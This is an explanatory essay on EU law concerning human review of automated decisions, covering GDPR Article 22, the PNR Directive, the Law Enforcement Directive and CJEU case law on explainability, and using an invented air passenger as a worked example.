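# Explainability as a precondition for human review of automated decisions under EU law

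## How an automated match is made, reviewed and explained

Authorities and companies in the European Union use software to select which air passengers to question, which loan applicants to refuse and which visa files to read closely. EU law often permits this on condition that a person checks the result, which is called human review. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a particular result. A reviewer who sees a result without any reasons for it may have very little to check. The central question in this area of law is therefore whether a duty to review automated results implies a duty to use only systems whose results people can understand.

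In most public bodies, an official still makes the final decision. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, drew on field research in migration and asylum administration and found that most systems there assist officials without replacing them. The best-known EU rule on the subject, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, so whether it applies depends largely on what the official actually does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a required human approval as a gate, because no decision can go through without it. They add that the person giving approval also needs the capacity, information and authority to influence the decision. A reviewer who has all three and considers the case provides meaningful human involvement, while one who routinely adopts the machine's output performs a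 token review.

### The legal sources

EU legislation mostly takes one of two forms. A regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a binding goal and leaves each state to write its own law to meet it, generally within two years, as the European Commission explains. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send their booking data (passenger name records, or PNR data) to a Passenger Information Unit in each country. Each unit follows its country's own law, which has to fit the directive.

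The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU is primary law and ranks above regulations and directives. Judges can therefore test either against it, as *Fundamental rights complaints in the preliminary reference procedure* sets out. Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter protect private life and personal data, Article 21 prohibits discrimination, and Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

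The testing usually starts in a national court. A judge who needs an answer on EU law can pause the case and refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The national court decides whether to refer, although a court of last instance generally must. The CJEU answers the question, and the national court then decides the dispute. According to the European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure*, the answer, strictly speaking, binds only the courts dealing with that case, but other national courts should take it into account and may not apply an EU act that the CJEU has found illegal.

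The PNR Directive came before the CJEU after a Belgian organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether the directive behind it was compatible with the Charter. The CJEU upheld the directive in 2022 by interpreting it in a way that satisfied the Charter, according to *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a case record from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Much of the detail about what human review must involve comes from that interpretation and does not appear in the directive's text.

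### One passenger, three systems

Maria, an invented passenger, has booked a long-haul flight to Brussels. A day before departure, the airline sends her booking data to the Belgian Passenger Information Unit, where software compares the data with databases or search rules. The CJEU calls a positive result at this stage a "hit" and uses "match" only for a hit that a person has individually reviewed and confirmed, though "verified match" is a safer term. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), and Passenger Information Units sent data on 0.11% to the police and other authorities, so reviewers discarded roughly four hits in five.

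Suppose Maria's hit comes from Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents, which lists her passport number. The reviewer can open the entry and check whether the number, issuing country, name and date of birth match the booking. It is clear what would count as an error, such as a mistyped digit or an entry that nobody deleted after Maria found the passport she had reported lost. If the screen shows only the word "hit", the reviewer doesn't know which database to open or which field to compare, but one more line of text would fix that.

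Searches by name are less reliable. The European Commission describes hits on passengers who only share a name with a wanted person, and says that a booking without a date of birth can make it impossible to confirm who the passenger is. One member state reported that it had to discard a large majority of its hits because such details were missing. In these cases, the reviewer understands why the computer produced the hit but doesn't have enough data about the passenger.

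A database hit can also be easy to understand as a comparison but come without a reason. Alerts in the Schengen Information System, the shared European database of wanted or missing persons and objects, often give too little detail about the offence behind them. In *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, François Biltgen (2024), a judge at the CJEU, recalls an early case of this kind that involved no complicated algorithm. Spain had turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because Germany had entered alerts on them, and the system gave no grounds for either alert. In 2006 the Court held the refusals unlawful. The Spanish authorities should first have established whether each of them posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and Germany should have supplied the information needed to judge that.

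A hit can also come from a written rule, such as one that flags anyone who flies a route that drug traffickers often use, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash. The European Commission uses this example for the directive's "pre-determined criteria", the search rules that units fix in advance to find people whom the police do not yet suspect. The reviewer can check whether the three conditions are true of Maria, which is worth doing because some booking records arrive with an email address in the field for payment details. She can also consider whether the conditions suggest drug trafficking in this case, since a woman flying to a parent's funeral might also buy a last-minute ticket with cash.

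The rule can therefore give a wrong result even when the software applies it exactly as written. The CJEU requires the criteria to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and it forbids the unit to pass on a hit if the review finds nothing capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion. A reviewer who sees only the result could still read the whole booking, but she wouldn't know that the cash payment mattered, so she would have no particular reason to find out who paid and why.

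The last version of the hit comes from a trained model, which gives Maria a score of 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards explains how such a model is trained. Developers show it data about past passengers and give positive feedback when it picks out someone with a terrorism conviction and negative feedback when it picks out the wrong person. They repeat this until its predictions are good enough to use. The model learns correlations, which may link late booking to frequent visits to the airport toilet, a combination no investigator would have written down as a rule.

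A reviewer who sees only the score can confirm that 0.87 is more than 0.80. If she knows which booking data the model used, she can also check that they are accurate. The score may not be a probability, although it looks like one. Unless somebody has established that about 87 in every 100 passengers with this score are involved in serious crime, it only ranks Maria above passengers with lower scores.

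It is also harder to say what would count as an error. Maria may be innocent, or the pattern behind the score may be an accident of the training data or a proxy for something the law forbids. Verfassungsblog gives the examples of a person's distance from the airport and a preference for travelling by bus, either of which can hint at ethnicity or religion. If the reviewer investigates Maria from scratch and finds nothing, the score alone cannot show whether the model made a mistake or picked up something the reviewer missed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, pushes the reviewer towards trusting the score.

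The CJEU expects reviewers to have objective criteria for verifying whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. Further enquiries about Maria can help with the first check. It is difficult to see how anyone could carry out the second from a score alone.

### General, individual and counterfactual explanations

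An authority might give several kinds of explanation. A general explanation describes how the system works for everybody, without mentioning Maria. For the written rule, this explanation is the rule itself. For the model, it would include the kinds of input data, how the developers trained the model, the weight of each factor if anyone can state it, and the choice of 0.80 as the threshold.

An individual explanation gives the reasons for the system's result for one person. Technical writers and Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, call this a local explanation. Under the written rule, it might list the route, a booking made 30 hours before departure and payment in cash. For a complex model, engineers often have to use a second program to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. That estimate can also be wrong, so the reviewer has to consider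 possible errors in both the score and its explanation.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. If Maria had paid by card, the rule would not have flagged her, and if she had booked ten days earlier, the model might have scored her at 0.76. These statements are short and need no mathematics, which makes them attractive for letters to the public. In policing, their drawback is that smugglers can use them to learn how to book without being flagged. They also don't show whether the factor should have counted. A counterfactual is nearly useless for the database hit, because it would only state that a different passport number would have produced no hit.

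### Fixed, self-learning, opaque and secret systems

Verfassungsblog likens training a model to taking a snapshot, which the developers then validate and put into use. If they leave the model unchanged after that, it is a fixed model, and the same booking will score 0.87 next month as it does today. A self-learning system keeps changing its own criteria, or their weights, as new data arrive, without a person approving the change. By the time Maria complains, her booking might score 0.74, and unless somebody kept a copy of the earlier version, no one can reproduce the result that led to her questioning. The 2022 ruling excludes self-learning systems from passenger screening. How far the exclusion applies to fixed models is less certain. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous, and another contribution to Verfassungsblog (2023) calls its exact scope debatable.

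Whether people can understand a system is separate from whether it changes. Designers may not understand a fixed neural network (a model with many layers of simulated neurons) even when they have just built it, while a simple points table could remain easy to read even if it updates itself every night.

For the purposes of review, a system is opaque when nobody can say why it produced a particular result, and merely secret when somebody can say but does not. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats both as forms of opacity and insists on asking to whom the system is opaque. Under "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know the reasons, but the institution could find them out if it wanted to. Under "standard" opacity, even the experts do not know how the patterns in the model came about. Under "deep" opacity, even the best expert could never find out.

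The British Home Office's visa-streaming tool is an example of simple secrecy. According to Palmiotto, it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels from 2015 to 2020, using nationality as one factor, and officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. The public learned of the practice only when two organisations challenged it in 2020, and the full details are still not public. A judge can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, to the court alone if necessary. If the model itself is opaque, the same order would produce a large file of numbers that doesn't explain the model's decisions.

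### Who needs the reasons

At least three audiences need reasons, and each needs different ones. The reviewer needs an explanation of the individual hit before it goes any further, and someone without statistical training must be able to check that explanation against the booking.

Maria needs enough information to decide whether to go to court. The CJEU holds that the authorities must ensure she can understand how the criteria and the programs work, but they need not reveal the criteria to her during the administrative procedure.

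The court that hears Maria's case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. Maria must also be able to examine them at that stage, except where State security is under threat. The supervisory authority, the independent body that monitors data protection, may inspect the criteria and databases too. It can look for discrimination across thousands of passengers, which a reviewer with a single file could not detect.

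A system can serve one of these audiences well and fail another. If the unit keeps its written rule confidential, the reviewer sees everything but Maria gets only an outline. Maria may be satisfied to learn by letter that paying by card would have avoided the trouble, but that won't show a judge whether the rule affects one ethnic group more than others. A court-appointed expert with the model and its training data might be able to test for that, but these won't help an official who has to clear a queue of hits before the planes land. In credit scoring, one company may even make the decision while another holds the reasons. Biltgen describes a German court's concern that the SCHUFA credit agency, which calculated the scores, would have no duty to explain them, while the bank that acted on them would be unable to.

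A reviewer needs the machine's reasons more when she has less other evidence to examine. Baum and Laux mention breast cancer screening, where software marks a possible abnormality on a scan and the radiologist examines the same scan together with the patient's history. She can therefore reject the mark without knowing how the software arrived at it. This is the best argument against reading a ban on opaque systems into every duty to review. Maria's reviewer lacks such evidence. Search rules and models exist to find people whom the police do not yet know, so she can infer little from a clean record or from the booking itself. Without useful independent evidence, she can examine only the machine's reasons, so a duty to review starts to limit which machines an authority may use.

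## 1978 to 2018: the rule against purely automated decisions and the dispute over a right to explanation

France restricted automated judgments of people in 1978, and EU law later took over much of its rule. The French law grew out of a scandal in 1974, when newspapers revealed SAFARI, a government project to use the social security number as a single identifier in all public files. People feared the state could then connect the files and organise a "hunt for the French", according to CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980), the first report of the data protection authority that the law created. The government forbade new connections between files without the Prime Minister's permission and appointed a commission of twelve to propose legislation.

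That body, the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), found few abuses and worried more about future ones. It was alarmed by computers' reputation for never making mistakes. The data could be wrong, or the reasoning could be biased while looking logical, and a computer could not be surprised by either. Its results would still carry authority, which the people who used it would usually have an interest in invoking. The commission accepted computers as an aid, provided that a person really exercised judgment before deciding. It gave the example of a court whose judgments are often overturned. The figures look bad, but the higher courts may have changed their own case law, or the court may have tried an interpretation that will one day prevail.

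The argument that a reviewer needs the machine's reasons is about fifty years old. The commission made it when considering officials who had to decide with the help of a computer model, which at that time happened mostly in planning transport, river basins or new towns. These officials usually couldn't analyze the model and had only common sense with which to question its impressive science, so in practice power would pass to the specialists who had built it. The commission therefore wanted those specialists to disclose their data and all the reasoning behind their programs. Where a decision affected people's liberties, the officials responsible would also have to declare that they had used such a model and be ready to answer questions from independent experts.

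### The French law of 6 January 1978

Article 2 of the final text, printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricted the use of automated processing that defines someone's profile or personality in decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on this processing at all. An administrative or private decision could not be based on it alone, so a ministry or a bank could use a computer profile if something else also supported the decision.

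Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them. This right applied even if an official had also considered the case. For example, if a bank clerk had personally approved a refusal, the customer could still ask for the reasoning behind the computer's result. Later EU legislation tied this right much more closely to the absence of human involvement.

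The right had limits from the start. For files on State security, defence and public security, a member of the new authority inspected the data on the person's behalf, and the person learned only that the checks had taken place. The law also gave officials no equivalent right, even though the commission had described how helpless they might be.

### Directive 95/46/EC

The EU's first general data protection law, Directive 95/46/EC of 1995, contained a similar rule. The fear behind it was close to the French one, although computers had become more capable. In its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), the Commission of the European Communities warned that a machine's result can look objective and incontrovertible, and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the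 GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, find two purposes in the preparatory documents: to let people contest decisions about them and to keep organisations responsible for the decisions they make. They consider the second more important.

Article 15 of the directive gave people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied when the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person. The article made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, both with conditions to protect the person, such as an arrangement that let them put forward their point of view.

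The right to reasons was in a separate provision, Article 12. Anyone could ask for "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data, "at least" where Article 15 applied. The words "at least" allowed member states to limit this right to Article 15 cases, in which no human had made the decision. A recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, added that the right should not harm trade secrets, but that secrecy could not justify refusing all information.

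The directive depended on national laws, which differed. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 1998 contained no general prohibition. People could only object by written notice, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*, so a person who never learned about the automation would never ask for a human. Lazcoz and de Hert report that authorities rarely enforced Article 15, few people understood it and organisations could easily get around it. The directive also didn't define how much a human had to do before a decision stopped being "solely" automated.

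### Article 22 GDPR, paragraph by paragraph

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. By then the worry had shifted towards profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, noted in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018, WP251) that people may not know they are being profiled. A profile can also lock a person into a category and limit the choices they are offered.

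Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a social benefit or entry to a country has legal effects. The standard example of a similarly significant effect is the rejection of an online credit application, while an advertisement for a fashion shop would not normally qualify. The French law required a profile, and the 1995 directive widened the rule to cover evaluations of personal aspects. Paragraph 1 requires neither, so it can cover a fine that follows automatically from a speed camera's reading.

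The word "right" led to a dispute over whether the paragraph is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If people have to invoke it, an organisation can automate its decisions and wait for objections, but if it is a prohibition, the organisation must involve a human beforehand or find an exception. The Working Party read it as a prohibition, partly because recital 71 describes when such decisions "should be allowed", which would be odd if they were generally lawful. During the 2017 consultation, critics complained in the IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* that the regulators had turned a simple right to opt out into a full ban. The CJEU sided with the regulators in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

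Paragraph 2 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Working Party interpreted necessity strictly and excluded cases where an effective and less intrusive method exists, but it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to sift them.

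Under paragraph 3, an organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph doesn't cover decisions authorised by law, for which the GDPR requires only "suitable" measures. The Working Party wanted the same three safeguards as a minimum there too, but its guidelines cannot add requirements to the regulation.

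**Paragraph 4** restricts the use of data on sensitive matters such as health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Even where an exception allows an automated decision, the decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. It can be hard to tell whether an organisation complies, because a computer can reconstruct sensitive facts from harmless ones. The French commission described this problem in 1975 and wanted to make reconstructing prohibited data a crime. To detect such reconstruction, someone has to understand what a model does with its inputs.

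Article 22 therefore provides for two human reviewers. One takes part before the decision, so the prohibition does not apply. The other steps in after an automated decision if the affected person asks for a review. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no individual right to learn about the first reviewer or to have access to them. Someone who receives a refusal may not know whether an employee spent an hour or three seconds on the file.

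### Where the GDPR mentions an explanation

The duties to give information are spread over several provisions, and only one of them mentions an explanation of the decision.

| Provision | When it matters | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the controller collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences |
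| Article 14(2)(g) | When the controller obtains the data elsewhere | The same information |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks for access, before or after a decision | The same information |
| Article 22(3) | After an automated decision under the contract or consent exception | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | As guidance on the safeguards for automated decisions | The Article 22(3) safeguards, specific information and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

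A recital helps judges interpret the articles but cannot impose a duty by itself. The legislators had considered putting the explanation into an article, where it would have been binding. In March 2014 the European Parliament proposed a text under which people could obtain "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The proposal would also have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final articles contain neither the explanation nor the word "predominantly".

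The Parliament's draft also explains the odd phrase "such assessment" in the recital. In the draft, it plainly referred to the assessment by a human. The final recital refers to human "intervention" instead, so the phrase's meaning is no longer obvious. If it kept its original sense, the person would receive a reviewer's reasons for the decision reached after re-examining the case. A reviewer could write those reasons without knowing how the software worked, for example by explaining that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. If "assessment" means the automated evaluation, the organisation has to explain the software's result.

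Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to give information about the logic "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers. For other cases, the Working Party called giving the same information good practice and relied on the general duty to process data fairly. An organisation that adds a genuine reviewer therefore moves its decisions outside the cases where the GDPR most clearly requires it to provide reasons. Adding a reviewer had no such effect under the French law of 1978, which let a customer demand the computer's reasoning whoever made the final decision.

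### The regulators' test for human involvement

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on how much human involvement is needed for a decision not to count as solely automated. The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision remains solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before risky processing, should also record how far humans are involved in the decision and at what stage.

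Under the guidelines, someone reviewing a decision after it is made should similarly assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the affected person has added.

According to Allen & Overy, the reviewer was to consider "all the available input and output data" under the draft of October 2017. For a loan, that would presumably mean what went into the software, such as income and payment history, and what came out, such as the score, but not the step between them. The final version changed this to "relevant" data, which is more sensible, since nobody can usefully read every available item, but also vaguer, because an organisation could decide that the inputs it doesn't show to its reviewers are irrelevant.

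Neither version explicitly requires reasons for the result. Read literally, the test requires authority, competence and access to data, and a reviewer could pass it by reaching her own decision from the file. The Working Party's own example supports this reading: a machine produces what is in effect a recommendation, a human reviews it, and the decision is no longer solely automated because the human also takes account of other factors. The guidelines don't address whether the human understood the recommendation.

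The case for reading more into the test rests on the terms "competence" and "actual influence". A loan officer may have a degree in finance and full permission to overrule the software, but if she can't tell a good score from a bad one, it is hard to call her competent to change it. Her influence may be only formal, because she couldn't say what was wrong with a score she wanted to overrule. This interpretation is reasonable, though the guidelines don't state it explicitly. It has little force where the reviewer has plenty of independent evidence, as the radiologist does when she can examine the scan herself.

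*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), which analyses later decisions by courts and data protection authorities, goes somewhat further than the guidelines. It treats review as rubber-stamping if the reviewer lacks either the authority to deviate from the output or the "interpretive criteria" to understand it, for instance knowing what a score measures and when it tends to be unreliable. The reviewer therefore needs more than access to the file, but not a full explanation of each result.

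The guidelines could also help reviewers indirectly. The Working Party expects a lender that relies on a credit score, even one from another company, to be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant. A lender that can do this could give its own staff the same explanation. However, the example appears under the duties for solely automated decisions, so it helps least when a reviewer has been involved from the start.

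### The right-to-explanation dispute

Soon after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, some commentators said it would give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi rejected this in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between general and individual explanations, and between explanations given before and after the decision. Since nobody can explain a specific decision before making it, they looked for a duty to explain it afterwards and found none that was binding.

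Their argument had three parts. Recital 71 is not binding, and the legislators had apparently left the explanation out of Article 22 on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 require information when the organisation collects or obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 can apply later, but it uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed about how the system works. They considered this a weakness and proposed ways to fix it.

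Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year with *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, normally someone without technical training, and should at least allow her to use her rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can cleanly separate the system from the decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a complete description of it and one person's data are enough to work out that person's result.

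The last point is convincing for simple systems, which are more common than the debate might suggest. Bygrave observes in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that many automated systems in public administration, such as those that calculate welfare benefits, apply fixed legal rules and leave no room for machine learning. Anyone with the rule and the claimant's income can see why the benefit is €312. Repeating the calculation of a large neural network would let a person verify her score, but she still might not know why she was refused.

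Selbst and Powles seem to have the better argument about the timing of Article 15. A person can ask for access after a decision, when information that could only be general beforehand might become specific. The identical wording is some evidence against this, but words such as "meaningful" naturally call for different information at different times. The CJEU largely supported a right to explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria in 2025.

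Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also defended a right, which they called "legibility", in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They argued that people should be able to understand both how an algorithm is built and how an organisation uses it. They recommended a test that organisations could use to check whether their own information was good enough. They accepted that trade secrets might limit what people are told, but thought data protection should generally weigh more. They also argued that a decision can count as solely automated even when a human takes part in name. This may be their most useful point for human review, because adding a nominal reviewer would then not deprive the person of the information that Articles 13 to 15 guarantee.

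The Working Party did not clearly take either side. On Articles 13 and 14, it wrote that the information should be comprehensive enough for the person "to understand the reasons for the decision". Two pages later, it wrote that Article 15(1)(h) concerns the consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and asked for the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". Its model answer to a rejected loan applicant lists the kinds of information the lender considered: the application form, earlier payment behaviour including arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. The answer does not identify which of these counted against the applicant.

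In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether a right to explanation would achieve much. They warned that the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the "meaningful information" that lawyers have in mind. They preferred explanations of one person's case to accounts of the whole model, but even explanations of single cases work less well when a system uses very many variables. They also described a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time and expertise to study an explanation and act on it, and someone who sees only her own case can hardly detect that a system treats a whole group badly. Edwards and Veale placed more hope in impact assessments, certification and better design from the start.

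Their objection is weaker when applied to a reviewer, who reviews decisions as part of her job, can be trained, and sees many cases. She might be able to use an explanation that would be wasted on an occasional customer. Their doubts about the quality of the explanations remain, since a misleading account of a score could mislead an employee as easily as a customer.

### Contesting or reviewing a decision without understanding it

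The most common argument for a right to explanation relies on Article 22(3) rather than recital 71. Article 22(3) gives people the right to contest a decision, and they cannot contest what they don't understand. The Working Party accepted this premise and wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". It also cited a Council of Europe text according to which people cannot effectively use their rights to object and to complain without knowing the reasoning. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that techniques for explaining AI systems are legally necessary for people to be able to contest decisions, but are not enough without genuine human oversight.

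Explainability is not strictly a precondition for human review. Suppose a lender's software rejects a loan application from a woman who has just started a better-paid job. She can send her new contract and ask for another decision, and an employee can work out whether she can afford the loan. Neither needs to know anything about the software. Courts of appeal sometimes do much the same when they hear a case afresh.

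Even in this easy case, some information about the software would help. The applicant might send payslips when the real problem was an unpaid bill belonging to someone else with her name. The employee may wonder whether the score already includes the new salary. If it does, the contract adds nothing new and the low score has another cause; if not, the score is out of date. A list of the data used and their dates would show which is true, so a reviewer can sometimes review the decision without an explanation of how the model weighed the data.

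In a much harder hypothetical case from the Working Party's guidelines, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit based on an analysis of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores. Her own repayment record may be perfect and every item in her file correct. The possible mistake is counting her neighbours' habits against her, and she cannot object to that criterion if she doesn't know about it. A reviewer who had her complete file but no reasons for the decision would see a good customer whose limit had been cut, and might well assume that the system had used information missing from the file.

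People can contest the facts or ask for a fresh decision without understanding the system, but they need access to its reasoning to contest that reasoning. Reviewers need only the file and enough time if the law expects them just to decide again on the evidence, but they also need access to the system's reasoning if they are supposed to notice irrelevant or discriminatory criteria. Article 22 doesn't state which of these tasks it means by "human intervention", which is perhaps the main reason its text alone cannot settle whether human review requires an explanation. Bygrave considers the provisions on automated decisions too narrow and ambiguous on their own and expects more from general rules inside and outside the GDPR.

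### Decisions made in several stages

All these arguments assume that a case reaches a reviewer. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined decisions that organisations make in stages, some automated and some not. Article 22 refers to "a decision", which suggests a single point at which to check for human involvement. In practice, software may sort the cases first and send only some to an employee.

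An employer may receive tens of thousands of applications and use software to select fifty. A panel with full authority then reads those fifty carefully, perhaps with an excellent explanation of each score. The appointment involves plenty of human review, but no person reviewed the applications that the software rejected. Binns and Veale also describe automated steps that leave a later human with hardly any choice, as when a low score removes options that an employee could otherwise have offered. They doubt that courts could find a single clear and consistent way to apply Article 22 to all such arrangements.

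An explanation given to the reviewer does not help people whose cases she never sees. Protecting them would require examining the sorting stage or treating its output as a decision in its own right, as the CJEU did with certain credit scores in SCHUFA. Police screening of air passengers is governed not by the GDPR but by other EU laws, which have their own rules on automated decisions.

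## 2016 to 2020: checking passenger-data hits by hand under the PNR Directive

The EU adopted two directives on police data on 27 April 2016, the same day as the GDPR. *Directive (EU) 2016/681*, the PNR Directive, lets member states screen air passengers by computer as long as a person checks every hit. Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, sets the general data protection rules for police and prosecutors. Member states had until May 2018 to write both into national law.

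### From the booking to the police

Airlines send the Passenger Information Unit whatever booking data they already hold under 19 headings, such as names, contact details, itinerary, payment, baggage, seat number and changes to the booking. They send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The duty covers flights between the EU and other countries. States may extend it to flights within the EU, and by 2020 all but one had announced they would.

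Airlines don't have to verify the data or ask passengers for more. Travel agencies, which in some countries make up to half of all bookings, often give the airline little more than a name. According to the European Commission, the agencies fear that airlines would use contact details to approach their customers directly. A reviewer may therefore have an almost empty record to work with, even if she understands the hit well.

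Before a flight arrives or leaves, Article 6(3) allows the unit to compare bookings with databases relevant to terrorism and serious crime, such as lists of wanted people, or with pre-determined criteria. National authorities told the Commission about criteria such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or baggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. The unit may also analyse stored bookings to write or update criteria.

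Article 6(4) requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and the unit must review them regularly with the police. They may never be based on a passenger's race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Nationality, which airlines may send, is not on this list. The Commission argued that nobody could base a criterion on sensitive data because the units' software filters them out. This is true of direct use, but a rule that combines nationality with a route could still pick out mainly one ethnic group, and someone would have to look at the rule or the people it flags to notice.

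Under Article 6(5), a person must individually review every hit "by non-automated means". Article 6(6) lets the unit send a hit to the police or another competent authority only case by case and after this review. Article 7(6) forbids those authorities to rely on the automated processing alone for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. Normally, therefore, a reviewer at the unit and an officer at the receiving authority both consider a hit before it harms a passenger. The officer may know less than the reviewer, because the unit can send just the result of the processing instead of the booking data.

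### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, the purpose of the review is to verify whether the police need to act under national law. The directive doesn't specify what the reviewer must see or understand, how much time she should have or how strong the suspicion must be. The words "by non-automated means" exclude review by a second computer, but little else. The best textual argument for a more demanding review is the verb "verify", since someone who only reads a name and the word "hit" before clicking "confirm" has not verified anything.

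The legislators expected the software to make mistakes. In a recital, they called for criteria that keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified to a minimum. Article 12(5) also lets a unit store a hit that a reviewer has rejected, so that the same false match doesn't come up again on the passenger's next flight.

The rules on records are much less helpful to anyone checking the reviewers. The unit must record who consulted or disclosed data, when and for what purpose, but the directive doesn't mention recording which criterion produced a hit or why the reviewer confirmed it. States must report to the Commission only how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged and how many passengers they identified for further examination, and they don't have to count false hits.

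By 2020 every state the Commission had assessed required manual review in its national law. Units enforced this requirement through software design and internal procedures. Such measures can stop hits from reaching the police without someone's approval, but they can't ensure that the reviewer has anything useful to examine.

Reviewers also had a legal task that the directive hardly mentions. The Schengen Information System contains alerts for many purposes besides terrorism and serious crime. Some states therefore did not compare bookings with it at all, and others used only certain categories of alert. A third group searched every category and relied on reviewers to remove the hits unrelated to the directive. These reviewers had to know the reason for an alert even when they were certain they had the right passenger.

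### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

Article 22 GDPR usually doesn't help a passenger who wants to know why the police flagged her, because the GDPR doesn't apply when competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The GDPR covers the airline's collection and transfer of booking data, while the Law Enforcement Directive largely covers what the passenger information unit and the police do with it. The PNR Directive adds more specific rules.

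Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the police counterpart of Article 22. It requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless EU or national law authorises them. An authorising law must contain appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | PNR Directive |
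|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Legal or similarly significant effects | Adverse legal effects or significant effects | Adverse legal effects or significant effects |
| Exceptions | Contract, explicit consent, authorising law | Authorising law | None |
| Human involvement | On request, after a decision under the contract or consent exception | A right that any authorising law must include | Review of every hit before it goes to the police |
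| Information about the logic | Yes, under Articles 13 to 15 | Not in the articles | Not in the articles |

Article 11 is stricter than the GDPR when a law authorises automated decisions, because it requires human intervention while the GDPR requires only "suitable" measures. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The PNR Directive is stricter still about human involvement, because it has no exceptions.

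The Law Enforcement Directive lets people ask which data the police hold and why, but its articles contain no equivalent of the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 38 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", the same puzzling phrase as in the GDPR's recital 71, but neither recital is binding. States may also restrict access to protect investigations, in which case the person can ask the supervisory authority to check on her behalf, much as under the French law of 1978.

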